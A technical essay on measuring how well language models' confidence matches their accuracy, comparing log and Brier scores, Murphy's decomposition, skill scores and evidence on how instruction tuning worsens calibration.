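A single wrong answer at a confidence of exactly 1 makes a model's average log score infinite. Token probabilities rarely cause this, because the softmax gives exactly 0 or 1 only through rounding. Stated confidence can easily cause it, since a chat model can write "100%". Confidence measured by agreement among samples can too. If a model has a 90% chance of producing a certain answer, ten samples will all agree on it about 35% of the time, and the measured confidence will then be 1.

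The usual remedy is clipping, in which the tester chooses a small number $\varepsilon$, lowers every confidence above $1-\varepsilon$ to $1-\varepsilon$, and raises every confidence below $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. The worst possible penalty is then $-\ln\varepsilon$, which is 4.61 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, 6.91 when it is 0.001 and 13.8 when it is one in a million.

The choice of clipping limit can decide which model wins. For example, two models might each get 97 of 100 answers right, with the first always reporting a confidence of 1 and the second always reporting 0.9. The first model's log score is 0.148 with a limit of 0.01, 0.208 with a limit of 0.001, and 0.414 with a limit of one in a million. The second model's score is 0.171 with all three limits, so the first model wins only with the limit of 0.01. A log score for stated confidences therefore means little unless the tester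 also gives the clipping limit and the number of answers it affected.

Clipping also weakens the incentive to report extreme probabilities honestly. With a limit of 0.01, reports of 0.99, 0.999 and 1 all get the same score, so the clipped score is still proper but no longer strictly proper.

The answer format may suggest a reasonable clipping limit. If a model states whole percentages, "100%" could be the rounded form of anything above 99.5%. Clipping at 0.995 uses the lower end of that range and gives a wrong answer a log-score penalty of 5.30. The limit is still partly arbitrary, but a tester who sets it before seeing the results can't use it to favour a model.

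### When the two scores disagree

The scores can also rank two models in opposite orders when neither model ever reports a confidence of 0 or 1. Suppose models A and B each answer the same 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A reports a confidence of 0.999 for 60 answers and gets 56 of them right, and it reports 0.6 for the other 40 and gets 24 right. Model B reports a confidence of 0.8 for every answer.

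| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.136 | 0.546 |
| Model B | 0.160 | 0.500 |

Model A has the better Brier score because it separates its better answers from its worse ones. Model B, which is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, has the better log score because model A is wrong four times at 99.9% confidence. Those four answers make up about half of model A's log total and 29% of its Brier total. The log ranking is sensitive to small changes. If one of the four had been right, or if model A had reported 0.99 instead of 0.999, it would have had the better score on both measures.

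Both rankings can be right, because each model is better for some users. Suppose again that checking an answer takes one hour. If a wrong answer wastes four hours, a user who trusts the model's confidence should skip the check whenever it is above 75%. A user of model A checks the 40 less certain answers and loses 16 hours to the four confident errors, for a total of 56 hours. A user of model B checks nothing and loses 80 hours. If a wrong answer wastes 100 hours instead, the threshold rises to 99%. The user of model A still skips 60 checks and now loses 440 hours in total, while the user of model B checks everything and loses 100.

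This connection between scores and decisions is exact. Consider a user who relies on an answer only if the confidence is at least $t$. Relative to someone who knew in advance which answers were right, this user loses something by checking a right answer or by relying on a wrong one. On a suitable scale, these losses are $1-t$ and $t$. Every well-behaved proper score for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted total of such losses over all thresholds, a result that Gneiting and Raftery credit to Mark Schervish. The weight is 2 at every threshold for the Brier score and $1/[t(1-t)]$ for the log score. A right answer with confidence $q$ makes the user lose $1-t$ at every threshold above $q$, so the totals are

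$$\int_q^1 2(1-t)\,dt = (1-q)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \int_q^1 \frac{1-t}{t(1-t)}\,dt = -\ln q,$$

which are the two scores. The log score's weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. It is the better summary for people who mostly face decisions where only near-certainty will do, while the Brier score suits a tester who has no reason to think that some thresholds matter more than others.

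Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, use the same result to score chat models that hide their probabilities. For each yes-or-no question, they draw a random threshold and find out only whether the model's probability is above it. To do this, they add a constant to the raw score of one answer token and see which answer the model gives. One such observation per question is enough for an unbiased estimate of either score, but the estimate can be much less precise for the log score. For the Brier score, the random threshold adds a variance of at most 1/3 per answer. For the log score with evenly spread thresholds, it adds $1/q - 1 - (\ln q)^2$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This is about 0.5 for $q = 0.5$ and about 951 for $q = 0.001$. Drawing more thresholds near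 0 and 1 keeps the log estimate more stable when the model makes confident errors.

### The case for the log score

The main theoretical argument for the log score is that, with three or more options, it is the only proper score determined entirely by the probability given to the correct option. Emir Shuford and colleagues proved this in 1966, assuming that the score varies smoothly. *In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) proves it without that assumption and argues that the log score is probably the only serious contender.

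The proof for smooth scores is short. Suppose that the penalty is $f(q_c)$, where $q_c$ is the probability given to the correct option. For three options with true probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the expected penalty is

$$p_1 f(q_1) + p_2 f(q_2) + p_3 f(1 - q_1 - q_2).$$

If honesty is optimal, the derivatives with respect to $q_1$ and $q_2$ must be zero at the true probabilities, so $p_1 f'(p_1) = p_2 f'(p_2) = p_3 f'(p_3)$. This has to hold for all possible probabilities, so $x f'(x)$ is constant and $f$ must be a multiple of the logarithm.

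Unlike the log score, the Brier score also depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong options, and the results can look unfair. Suppose that on a four-option question, one model gives 0.60 to the correct option and 0.40 to a single wrong one, while another gives 0.52 to the correct option and 0.16 to each of the others. The second model gets the better Brier score, 0.307 against 0.320, despite giving the correct option less probability. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, looked for such reversals in five years of a Stanford exam on which 1,030 students gave probabilities to four options per question. Under a quadratic score, which ranks answers exactly as the Brier score does, reversals would have occurred on every question in every year. On one question, the most extreme reversal would have involved 28% of the class.

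McCutcheon uses a coin and a die to argue that these reversals are wrong in principle. Someone tosses a coin and rolls the die only if the coin lands tails. Two forecasters both give heads a probability of 0.7 but disagree about the die. The coin lands heads, so the die is not rolled. The Brier score still ranks one forecaster above the other, although there is no evidence about who was right about the die.

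Gneiting and Raftery say it is debatable whether a score should depend only on the probability near the true value. They note that atmospheric scientists want a score to give credit for near misses, such as a forecast of 19 degrees when the temperature is 20. The Brier score doesn't give this credit either, so this is a weak argument for using it.

A second argument for the log score is that a model's scores on independent answers sum to the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the whole set of outcomes. In the example, model A's total was 54.6 and model B's was 50.0, so the observed outcomes were almost 100 times as probable under model B's forecasts.

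The Brier scores of independent events don't add up to the Brier score of the joint forecast, and the two methods can rank forecasters differently. In McCutcheon's example, one forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo, and another gives 1/3 and 4/5. Both treat the events as independent, and it rains in both cities. Adding the separate scores for each city favours the second forecaster, with 0.48 against 0.50 (lower is better). Scoring the four possible combinations as one forecast favours the first, with 0.75 against 0.84. The log score favours the second forecaster under both methods.

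These arguments matter less for most calibration tests of chat models. When the event is "this answer is right", there are only two outcomes, and the probability of one determines the probability of the other. Every proper score then depends only on the probability assigned to the actual outcome, and Bickel notes that the Brier and log scores rank single forecasts identically. Their averages can still rank models differently, as with models A and B, but the theorem of Shuford and colleagues is no reason to prefer the log score in the two-outcome case.

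### The case for the Brier score

Most objections to the log score concern its unlimited penalties. Shuford and colleagues thought it impossible to use in practice, because no teacher can give a student a score of minus infinity. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the score makes giving zero probability to a very unlikely event "an unforgivable sin". He also thought it too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, since there is usually no good reason to choose one in 100,000 over one in 10 billion.

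McCutcheon replies that the penalties are reasonable for anyone who avoids exact zeros. If an event given a probability of one in a trillion happens, the penalty is only about 40 bits, or 28 in natural logarithms. If the true probability is one in 100,000, reporting one in 10 billion raises the expected log score by only about 0.0001, because the event almost never happens. An infinite penalty suits an exact zero because someone who really gave an event no chance would bet any amount against it.

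This reply is convincing for careful forecasters but less so for chat models, because it assumes that extreme confidence is nearly right. Chat models can be badly overconfident, as GPT-4.1 mini was on Humanity's Last Exam. Writing "100%" also doesn't show that a model would accept unlimited bets. The model may only be using a common round number, in which case an infinite penalty mostly measures a habit of wording.

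Selten also made a positive argument for the quadratic score in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (Selten, 1998), showing that four properties single it out, up to a change of scale. The log score has three of them but lacks the fourth, which he calls neutrality. If one of two theories is true, the expected loss in score from believing the wrong one should be the same whichever it is. The Brier loss $(q-p)^2$ is symmetric in this way. Under the log score, the loss is 0.148 for reporting 0.999 when the truth is 0.95, but 0.046 for reporting 0.95 when the truth is 0.999.

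McCutcheon rejects neutrality because the symmetry can disappear when the forecasters also forecast other events. Suppose one forecaster reports 1/2 for an event whose true probability is 1/4, and the other reports 1/4 for a separate event whose true probability is 1/2. The expected Brier penalties for these errors are equal. Now let each forecaster also report the correct probability for the other's event, and score their forecasts over the four possible combinations of outcomes. The expected penalties become 4/64 and 5/64, although neither forecaster has made a new error. Under the log score, the additional correct forecasts leave both penalties unchanged. Neutrality is also questionable for calibration tests on practical grounds, since false certainty is often more harmful than excess caution.

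The two scores usually give similar rankings. When Bickel totalled the Stanford students' scores over a 15-question exam, the rankings under the quadratic and log scores had a correlation of 0.991. An individual's rank can still change a lot. Bickel describes an earlier experiment with 30 weather forecasters in which one participant rose 11 places under the quadratic score.

The Brier score is probably the better main measure for stated confidences, because it needs no clipping and a few round numbers, such as 100%, can't dominate it. The log score is more useful for token probabilities, which can express the difference between 99% and 99.9%, and for decisions where that difference matters. Reporting both takes little extra work, and if they disagree, it is worth looking at the model's most confident errors.

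## Separating calibration from discrimination and difficulty

The Brier score and the log score both depend on calibration, discrimination, and how often the model is right. To isolate the effect of accuracy, suppose a model gives every answer in a domain the same confidence, equal to its accuracy there. The model is perfectly calibrated and has no discrimination, but its scores still vary widely between domains.

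| Accuracy and confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.199 |

Harder questions alone can raise the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.25, and a fall to 0.0475 doesn't mean that calibration has improved. For a calibrated model, the Brier and log-likelihood scores are worst when the chance of a correct answer is 50%, because the outcome is then hardest to predict. A domain where the model nearly always fails can therefore produce a better score than an easy one.

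The same problem affects comparisons of two models on one set of questions. Weather forecasters all predict the same event, such as whether it will rain, but each model's confidence is about whether its own answer is right. A model with 95% accuracy and 95% confidence in every answer gets a Brier score of 0.0475, the same as a model with 5% accuracy and 5% confidence in every answer.

### Murphy's decomposition

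The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated these influences on the Brier score in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). To derive his result, group the $n$ answers by confidence, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ answers with confidence $p_k$, of which a share $\bar y_k$ are right. Let $\bar y$ be the overall accuracy. The average Brier score within a group is

$$(p_k - \bar y_k)^2 + \bar y_k(1-\bar y_k),$$

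by the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, with the observed frequency in place of the true probability. The second term, averaged over all groups, is

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k) = \bar y(1-\bar y) - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2,$$

because the average of the squares $\bar y_k^2$ is $\bar y^2$ plus the variance of $\bar y_k$. Putting the two together gives

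$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability measures calibration error as the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures discrimination as the spread in accuracy across confidence levels, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, not on how unsure the model is, and equals the Brier score of a forecast that always gives that accuracy as its confidence.

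The log score splits in the same way, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ replacing squared distance and the entropy $H$ replacing $\bar y(1-\bar y)$:

$$\text{Log} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}D(\bar y_k\,\|\,p_k) - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}D(\bar y_k\,\|\,\bar y) + H(\bar y).$$

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proves that every strictly proper score has a decomposition of this form. It also shows that if forecaster A is better informed than forecaster B, A's resolution is never lower than B's. Here, A is better informed if someone with only A's probabilities could statistically imitate B's by adding random noise.

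The decomposition explains why the two scores disagreed about models A and B in the previous section. Model B's confidence was always 0.8, the same as its accuracy, so its reliability and resolution terms are both zero and its score equals the uncertainty term. Model A's confidence was higher on answers that were more likely to be right, but only 93% of its answers at 99.9% confidence were right.

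| Model A | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.160 | 0.136 |
| Log score | 0.130 | 0.084 | 0.500 | 0.546 |

Under the Brier score, model A gains about ten times as much from discrimination as it loses through miscalibration. Under the log score, it loses more than it gains, because the divergence between 93% and 99.9% is large.

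*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* points out that each term is also a difference between the scores of two forecasts. Reliability is how much the model's score would improve if we replaced each confidence with the observed accuracy at that confidence. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecast scores than the constant forecast.

Separating calibration from discrimination matters in practice because only poor calibration is easy to fix. Zhu and Ebert, who write about verifying weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. Temperature scaling, for example, divides a model's raw scores by a fitted constant. This changes the model's confidences but keeps distinct confidences distinct, so any improvement in the expected log score comes entirely from better calibration, as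 Plaud and colleagues observe.

### What binning leaves out

Murphy's formula is exact only if all answers in a group have the same confidence. Token probabilities rarely repeat, so testers put them in bins and use each bin's average confidence. The Brier score then has two additional terms:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty} + V - 2C,$$

where $V$ is the average variance of confidence within bins and $C$ is the average covariance between confidence and outcome within bins. The bin described earlier, with 100 answers at 0.81 (95 right) and 100 at 0.89 (75 right), has a Brier score of 0.137. As a single bin, it has zero reliability and resolution and an uncertainty of 0.1275. The missing 0.0096 comes from $V$ and $C$, which pick up the fact that the more confident answers were less accurate.

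Using a separate group for every confidence value does not solve the problem if few values repeat. If every confidence is unique, each group has one answer and an "accuracy" of 0 or 1. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that resolution and uncertainty then cancel, and reliability equals the whole score. The model therefore appears to discriminate perfectly and to be badly calibrated.

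Small groups cause a milder version of this error. If a perfectly calibrated model's 100 answers fall into ten groups, and $p(1-p)$ averages 0.16 across the groups, chance alone gives the model an expected reliability error of 0.016. With 1,000 answers, the expected error is 0.0016. Chance inflates resolution in the same way. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that decomposing a sample score therefore overestimates what recalibration could achieve. Stated confidences are easier to handle because chat models use few distinct values, so a large test has many answers at each.

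### Skill scores

Dividing by the score of a reference forecaster makes results from different domains easier to compare. The skill score is the percentage improvement on that reference:

$$\text{Skill} = 100\% \times \left(1 - \frac{S}{S_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 100%, one that only matches the reference has 0%, and a worse one has negative skill, without limit. If the reference always reports the domain's own accuracy, $S_{\text{ref}}$ is the uncertainty term, and

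$$\text{Skill} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

All three constant forecasts at the start of this section have a skill of zero. Positive skill requires more resolution than calibration error.

Testers should compute skill separately for each domain. Suppose a model is right on 80% of science questions and 50% of law questions, and a test has equal numbers of both. If the model reports 0.8 for every science answer and 0.5 for every law answer, it has no skill within either domain. On the pooled test, however, its Brier score is 0.205, compared with 0.2275 for a constant forecast of 0.65. This is a skill of about 10%, and it comes only from telling science questions from law questions.

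Pooling can also hide miscalibration. If the model reports 0.65 for everything, it is calibrated on the pooled test, but 15 points underconfident on science and 15 points overconfident on law. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives a general formula that divides the expected score into the calibration error, the loss from ignoring some further piece of information, and the remaining uncertainty. Here, the Brier score of 0.2275 consists of a calibration error of 0, a loss of 0.0225 from ignoring the subject, and a remaining uncertainty of 0.205.

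### Stated confidence against a hidden-state probe

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang et al., 2026) applies Murphy's decomposition to two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets ten times, and stated a confidence from 1 to 100 each time. The paper also uses a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability that an answer will be right from the model's internal activations just before it writes the answer. The probe was trained only on TriviaQA, so the other three datasets are held-out domains. The table gives the paper's results for Qwen, along with skill calculated from those results using each dataset's average accuracy as the reference.

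| Dataset (accuracy) | Confidence | Brier | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (73%) | Stated | 0.184 | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.194 | 5% |
| | Probe | 0.081 | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 59% |
| EntityQuestions (27%) | Stated | 0.455 | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.207 | −120% |
| | Probe | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.196 | 51% |
| NQ-open (44%) | Stated | 0.416 | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.249 | −67% |
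| | Probe | 0.177 | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.246 | 28% |
| SimpleQA (7%) | Stated | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 | −694% |
| | Probe | 0.076 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 | −25% |

The Brier score for stated confidence was 0.27 higher on EntityQuestions than on TriviaQA. The reliability term accounts for 0.245 of the increase, so this is mostly a calibration failure. Qwen got far fewer answers right but remained confident. The probe's reliability error stayed near zero, which means its estimates fell along with accuracy.

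Raw Brier scores can be misleading. The probe's best score, 0.076, was on SimpleQA, but this was its worst result relative to the reference, because always reporting the model's 7% accuracy would have scored 0.061. On this dataset, the probe could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones and was also somewhat miscalibrated. Raw resolution shouldn't be compared between domains either, because it can't exceed uncertainty, which differs between them. The probe's resolution was 59% of uncertainty on TriviaQA and 7% on SimpleQA.

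The choice of reference can reverse the verdict on the probe's SimpleQA result:

| Reference on SimpleQA | Reference's Brier score | Probe's skill |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA's own average accuracy (7%) | 0.061 | −25% |
| TriviaQA's average accuracy (73%) | 0.501 | 85% |
| Qwen's stated confidence | 0.532 | 86% |

The right reference for a skill score depends on the decision. Using the model's average accuracy in the new domain tests whether its confidences are more useful than knowing that average, but only someone with graded answers from that domain can calculate it. Without such answers, a user might assume the model's average accuracy from the source domain. That is a weak reference after a large fall in accuracy, so high skill against it may show only that the model became less confident. Qwen's stated confidence was slightly worse than even this reference. For someone choosing between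 two sources of confidence, the right reference is the rival source, but beating a very bad rival proves little. If the rival is another model, its answers differ too, so the skill score no longer compares forecasts of the same events.

Skill scores also become unstable when uncertainty is small. The −694% for stated confidence on SimpleQA is extreme partly because the reference's score is close to zero. This skill score would dominate an average across datasets. It is safer to report the plain difference from the reference as well.

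Qwen sometimes failed to state a usable confidence, most often on NQ-open, where it gave one for only 72% of answers. The two rows for a dataset therefore cover slightly different sets of answers. The researchers also report a binning remainder of 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence, but the published terms for Qwen on NQ-open add up to 0.433, 0.017 more than the Brier score. Both problems make the figures less precise, but neither is large enough to affect the main comparison. Ministral's results were similar, and on SimpleQA its probe scored 0.116, about twice the constant forecast's 0.059.

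The probe mostly separated questions that Qwen could answer from questions it couldn't. It was less good at separating right from wrong answers to the same question, where Xi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.65.

### Confidence for gated automation

In gated automation, software acts on answers whose confidence is above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compares eight sources of confidence for this purpose. The paper tests Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 10,705 questions, about 98% of them from SQuAD, a dataset where the answer is a phrase in a given passage. The model answered 81% of the questions correctly.

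The table includes six of the eight. The trained head is a linear classifier on the model's final internal state, much like Xi's probe. The random forest classifier uses only the text of the passage, question and answer. Laya is a separate model built to return probabilities for yes-or-no questions. For the self-judge row, Gemma graded its own answer in a second call. Coverage is the share of answers that software could accept while keeping at least 95% of them correct.

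| Source of confidence | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | Brier after rescaling | Coverage at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 62.1% |
| Random forest | 0.30 | 0.095 | 0.06 | 0.194 | 0.10 | 22.7% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.134 | 0.10 | 15.4% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.2% |
| Self-judge | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
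| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0% |
| Constant at 81% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0% |

The trained head's ECE is three times that of stated confidence, and its Brier score only ties with the constant's. But the head has the highest resolution, and its calibration error was easy to remove. The researchers rescaled each source's confidences with Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept on the log-odds, and tested the result on held-out answers. The head's reliability error fell to 0.0001, and its Brier score became the best of all. Rescaling barely improved stated confidence, which took only eight distinct values and rarely separated right answers from wrong ones.

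About half of the head's calibration error seems to come from grading. The training questions had one reference answer each, while the test questions often had several, so the grader accepted more answers in the test. Grading the test against a single reference lowered accuracy from 81% to 74% and the head's reliability error from 0.07 to 0.03.

Rescaling worked this well with graded answers from the same domain. On six datasets outside the training data, the head's average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.88 on the original test. Its coverage at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%, even with a threshold chosen on the new answers. Gemma's own accuracy ranged from 50% to 82% across these datasets, so a calibrated constant prediction would have had a Brier score between 0.25 and 0.15. Alves and Vermeersch say that their data do not separate the effect of lower accuracy from that of the shift in the head's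 scores.

### Proper scores or ECE?

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that calibration measures should play no part in judging how good a model's probabilities are. A miscalibrated model can support better decisions than a perfectly calibrated constant forecast. Reporting accuracy beside ECE doesn't show which model to choose when one has lower ECE and the other has higher accuracy, but a proper score does. They recommend dividing the proper score by that of the best constant forecast. The result equals 1 minus the skill score, and a value above 1 means the model is worse than the constant forecast.

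In one of their image-classification examples, a recalibrated classifier had a normalised log score of 0.101. A different classifier scored 0.092 without recalibration. Lower scores are better, so the second classifier gave better probabilities overall, even though about 20% of its score came from miscalibration.

They do see a use for calibration measures during development, but prefer one they call calibration loss:

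$$\text{calibration loss} = S_{\text{raw}} - S_{\text{recalibrated}}.$$

The developer fits the recalibration on separate data or by cross-validation, so that the result estimates the gain recalibration would give in practice. Results from GPT-2, an early language model, show why recalibration is useful. When GPT-2 classified the sentiment of film reviews, its normalised log score was 0.917 without examples in the prompt and 1.073 with four examples, so the examples seemed to make it worse than a constant prediction. After recalibration the scores were 0.495 and 0.404, which shows that the examples had improved discrimination but miscalibration had hidden the improvement.

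ECE has no such interpretation because it uses absolute distance, which does not correspond to any proper score, so ECE cannot be subtracted from one. ECE can also understate serious miscalibration. One speech system had an ECE under 0.09, but recalibration cut its normalised log score from 1.966 to 0.008.

Ferrer and Ramos are convincing about how to choose between models for a known domain. Their argument is weaker for a test of distribution shift, where the aim is often to find out why a score changed. In one of their own simulations, an overconfident classifier, an underconfident one and a calibrated one on harder data all had the same normalised log score. A tester could not tell from that score alone whether to recalibrate the model or accept that the new domain was harder.

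Measuring calibration is useful even when nobody can change the model, because users can still change how they use it. If they learn that answers given at 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time in a new domain, they can start checking those answers, which amounts to recalibrating by hand.

Calibration loss and Murphy's reliability term can both diagnose such a problem, and they fit better with the proper scores than ECE does. ECE is useful mainly because it is easier to interpret. An ECE of 0.22 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 22 percentage points on average, whereas a reliability of 0.07 is a squared quantity that few readers could interpret. With the same bins, reliability is at least the square of ECE, so a large ECE always means that miscalibration is worsening the Brier score, apart from sampling noise.

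## How instruction tuning changes calibration

Instruction tuning usually makes a model more accurate but its token probabilities less well calibrated. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) trace this finding to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, a model tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is a form of preference tuning. Kadavath and colleagues had briefly tested one tuned model in 2022 and found it badly calibrated too.

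### Six models before and after tuning

Researchers had mostly tested tuned models in the chat format, which uses special markers to divide a conversation into user and assistant turns, so the format itself might have caused the poor calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of tuning from the effect of the chat format. They used a small and a large model from each of three families, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They tested each model as a base model, as a tuned model with the same plain prompt, and as a tuned model in the chat format. The models answered MMLU questions, and the researchers recorded the probabilities of the four option letters.

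On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised ECE by 0.131 and the Brier score by 0.065. The chat format raised accuracy by another 1.1 points, ECE by 0.027 and the Brier score by 0.015, so tuning accounted for more than four-fifths of the total rise in ECE. The table shows the results for the two Qwen3 models, with skill calculated against a constant forecast equal to each version's accuracy.

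| Model | Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Base | 67.7% | 0.043 | 0.171 | 22% |
| | Tuned, plain prompt | 69.8% | 0.240 | 0.239 | −14% |
| | Tuned, chat format | 73.0% | 0.242 | 0.246 | −24% |
| Qwen3 30B | Base | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.114 | 25% |
| | Tuned, plain prompt | 82.1% | 0.113 | 0.128 | 13% |
| | Tuned, chat format | 83.2% | 0.137 | 0.143 | −2% |

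The rise in the Brier score understates how much the models' confidences worsened, because higher accuracy should have lowered the score. For Qwen3 4B, the score of a constant forecast equal to the model's average accuracy improved from 0.219 in the base version to 0.197 in the chat version, while the model's own score worsened from 0.171 to 0.246. In the chat format, both models' confidences scored worse than their constant forecasts.

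The harm to calibration varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest ECE in the chat format, at 0.109, and Gemma 3 4B had the highest, at 0.421. Gemma 3 4B's Brier score was 0.416, and it would have been 0.419 if the model had been 100% confident in every answer, so tuning had left it almost always certain. Size explains only part of the variation, since Gemma 3 27B was worse calibrated than Llama 3.1 8B.

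The paper describes these scores as covering all four options. But Gemma was right 58% of the time, and at that accuracy a Brier score averaged over four options cannot exceed 0.32. The published figures therefore probably cover only the chosen answer, and the skill calculation assumes that they do.

### Discrimination after tuning

Tuned models' token probabilities still help to identify wrong answers. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) tested 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions and found all of them miscalibrated. But in models that did well on the questions, wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than right ones. In a 2024 version of the paper, which covered 14 models and five datasets, average AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which was right only 29% of the time, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo,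 which was right 87% of the time.

In Murphy's decomposition, most of these models have a large reliability error but still have useful resolution. The more accurate models had higher AUROCs (a correlation of 0.83), but accuracy had no significant correlation with ECE (−0.21). A more capable model can therefore get a better Brier score through higher resolution and, once accuracy is above 50%, lower uncertainty, even if its calibration is no better. The evidence that calibration does not improve with capability is weak, though, because with only 14 models the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between accuracy and ECE runs from about −0.67 to 0.36.

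The remaining discrimination between right and wrong answers is useful. Plaut and colleagues scored a right answer as 1 point, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −2. They used 20 graded questions to choose a probability threshold below which each model would abstain. Abstaining below the threshold raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and Llama 3 70B's from 35.2 to 46.5.

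Discrimination also depends on the kind of question. Average accuracy was 59% on WinoGrande, a set of ambiguous-pronoun puzzles, and 58% on HellaSwag, another of the five datasets. But average AUROC was 0.58 on WinoGrande and 0.68 on HellaSwag.

### Why tuning harms calibration

Preference tuning can make a model's answers less diverse. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B. A model trained with the log score to predict their choices does best by assigning A a probability of 70%. A model trained to maximise reward does best by always replying with A, because its expected reward rises with A's probability. Developers usually limit this effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. Xiao and colleagues call the loss of diversity preference collapse. They argue that it carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where a tuned model puts too much probability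 on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

Their evidence is four preference-tuned models with ECEs of 0.14 to 0.20 on exam questions. These figures are probably higher than typical, because the researchers were testing a fine-tuning method to repair calibration and chose badly calibrated models. They passed over the official Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was decently calibrated in their tests.

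Nakkiran and colleagues made a more informative comparison, using three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies. They measured confidence by agreement among samples and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Their theory predicts this, because DPO is the only one of the three training stages that does not minimise the log score. Pretraining can't explain the difference, since all three versions share it, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

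A second possible cause is the reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of replies and then scores new replies during reinforcement learning. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added random confidence scores to replies that people had preferred or rejected. Given two copies of the same reply, reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with higher stated confidence, even if people had rejected the reply.

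Ordinary reinforcement learning affected calibration less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. It slightly raised Mistral 7B's ECE on five of six datasets when the model answered directly, but lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE on five of six when the model reasoned first. The largest fall was on school mathematics, where ECE went from 0.437 to 0.257 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. These figures imply an average confidence of about 99% both before and after training, so ECE fell because the model was right more often.

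Changing the reward model provides better evidence. Leng and colleagues retrained one to favour high confidence on preferred replies and low confidence on rejected ones. With the same training prompts, Llama 3 8B's ECE on common-sense questions was 0.121 using the retrained reward model and 0.222 using the original. This suggests that a reward model's bias can make a language model overconfident when it states its confidence as a number, but it does not explain overconfidence in the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters.

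Supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration, according to Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*. Normally, the training target gives a probability of 1 to the token in the demonstration and 0 to every other token. Label smoothing takes a small share $\beta$ of that probability and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary. If token $v$ really comes next with probability $p_v$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the loss is lowest when the model gives $v$ a probability of

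$$(1-\beta)\,p_v + \frac{\beta}{|V|}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the smoothed loss is lowest when a token that is certain to come next gets a probability just above 0.9. The loss is therefore not a proper score, and it improves calibration by counteracting overconfidence rather than by rewarding true probabilities.

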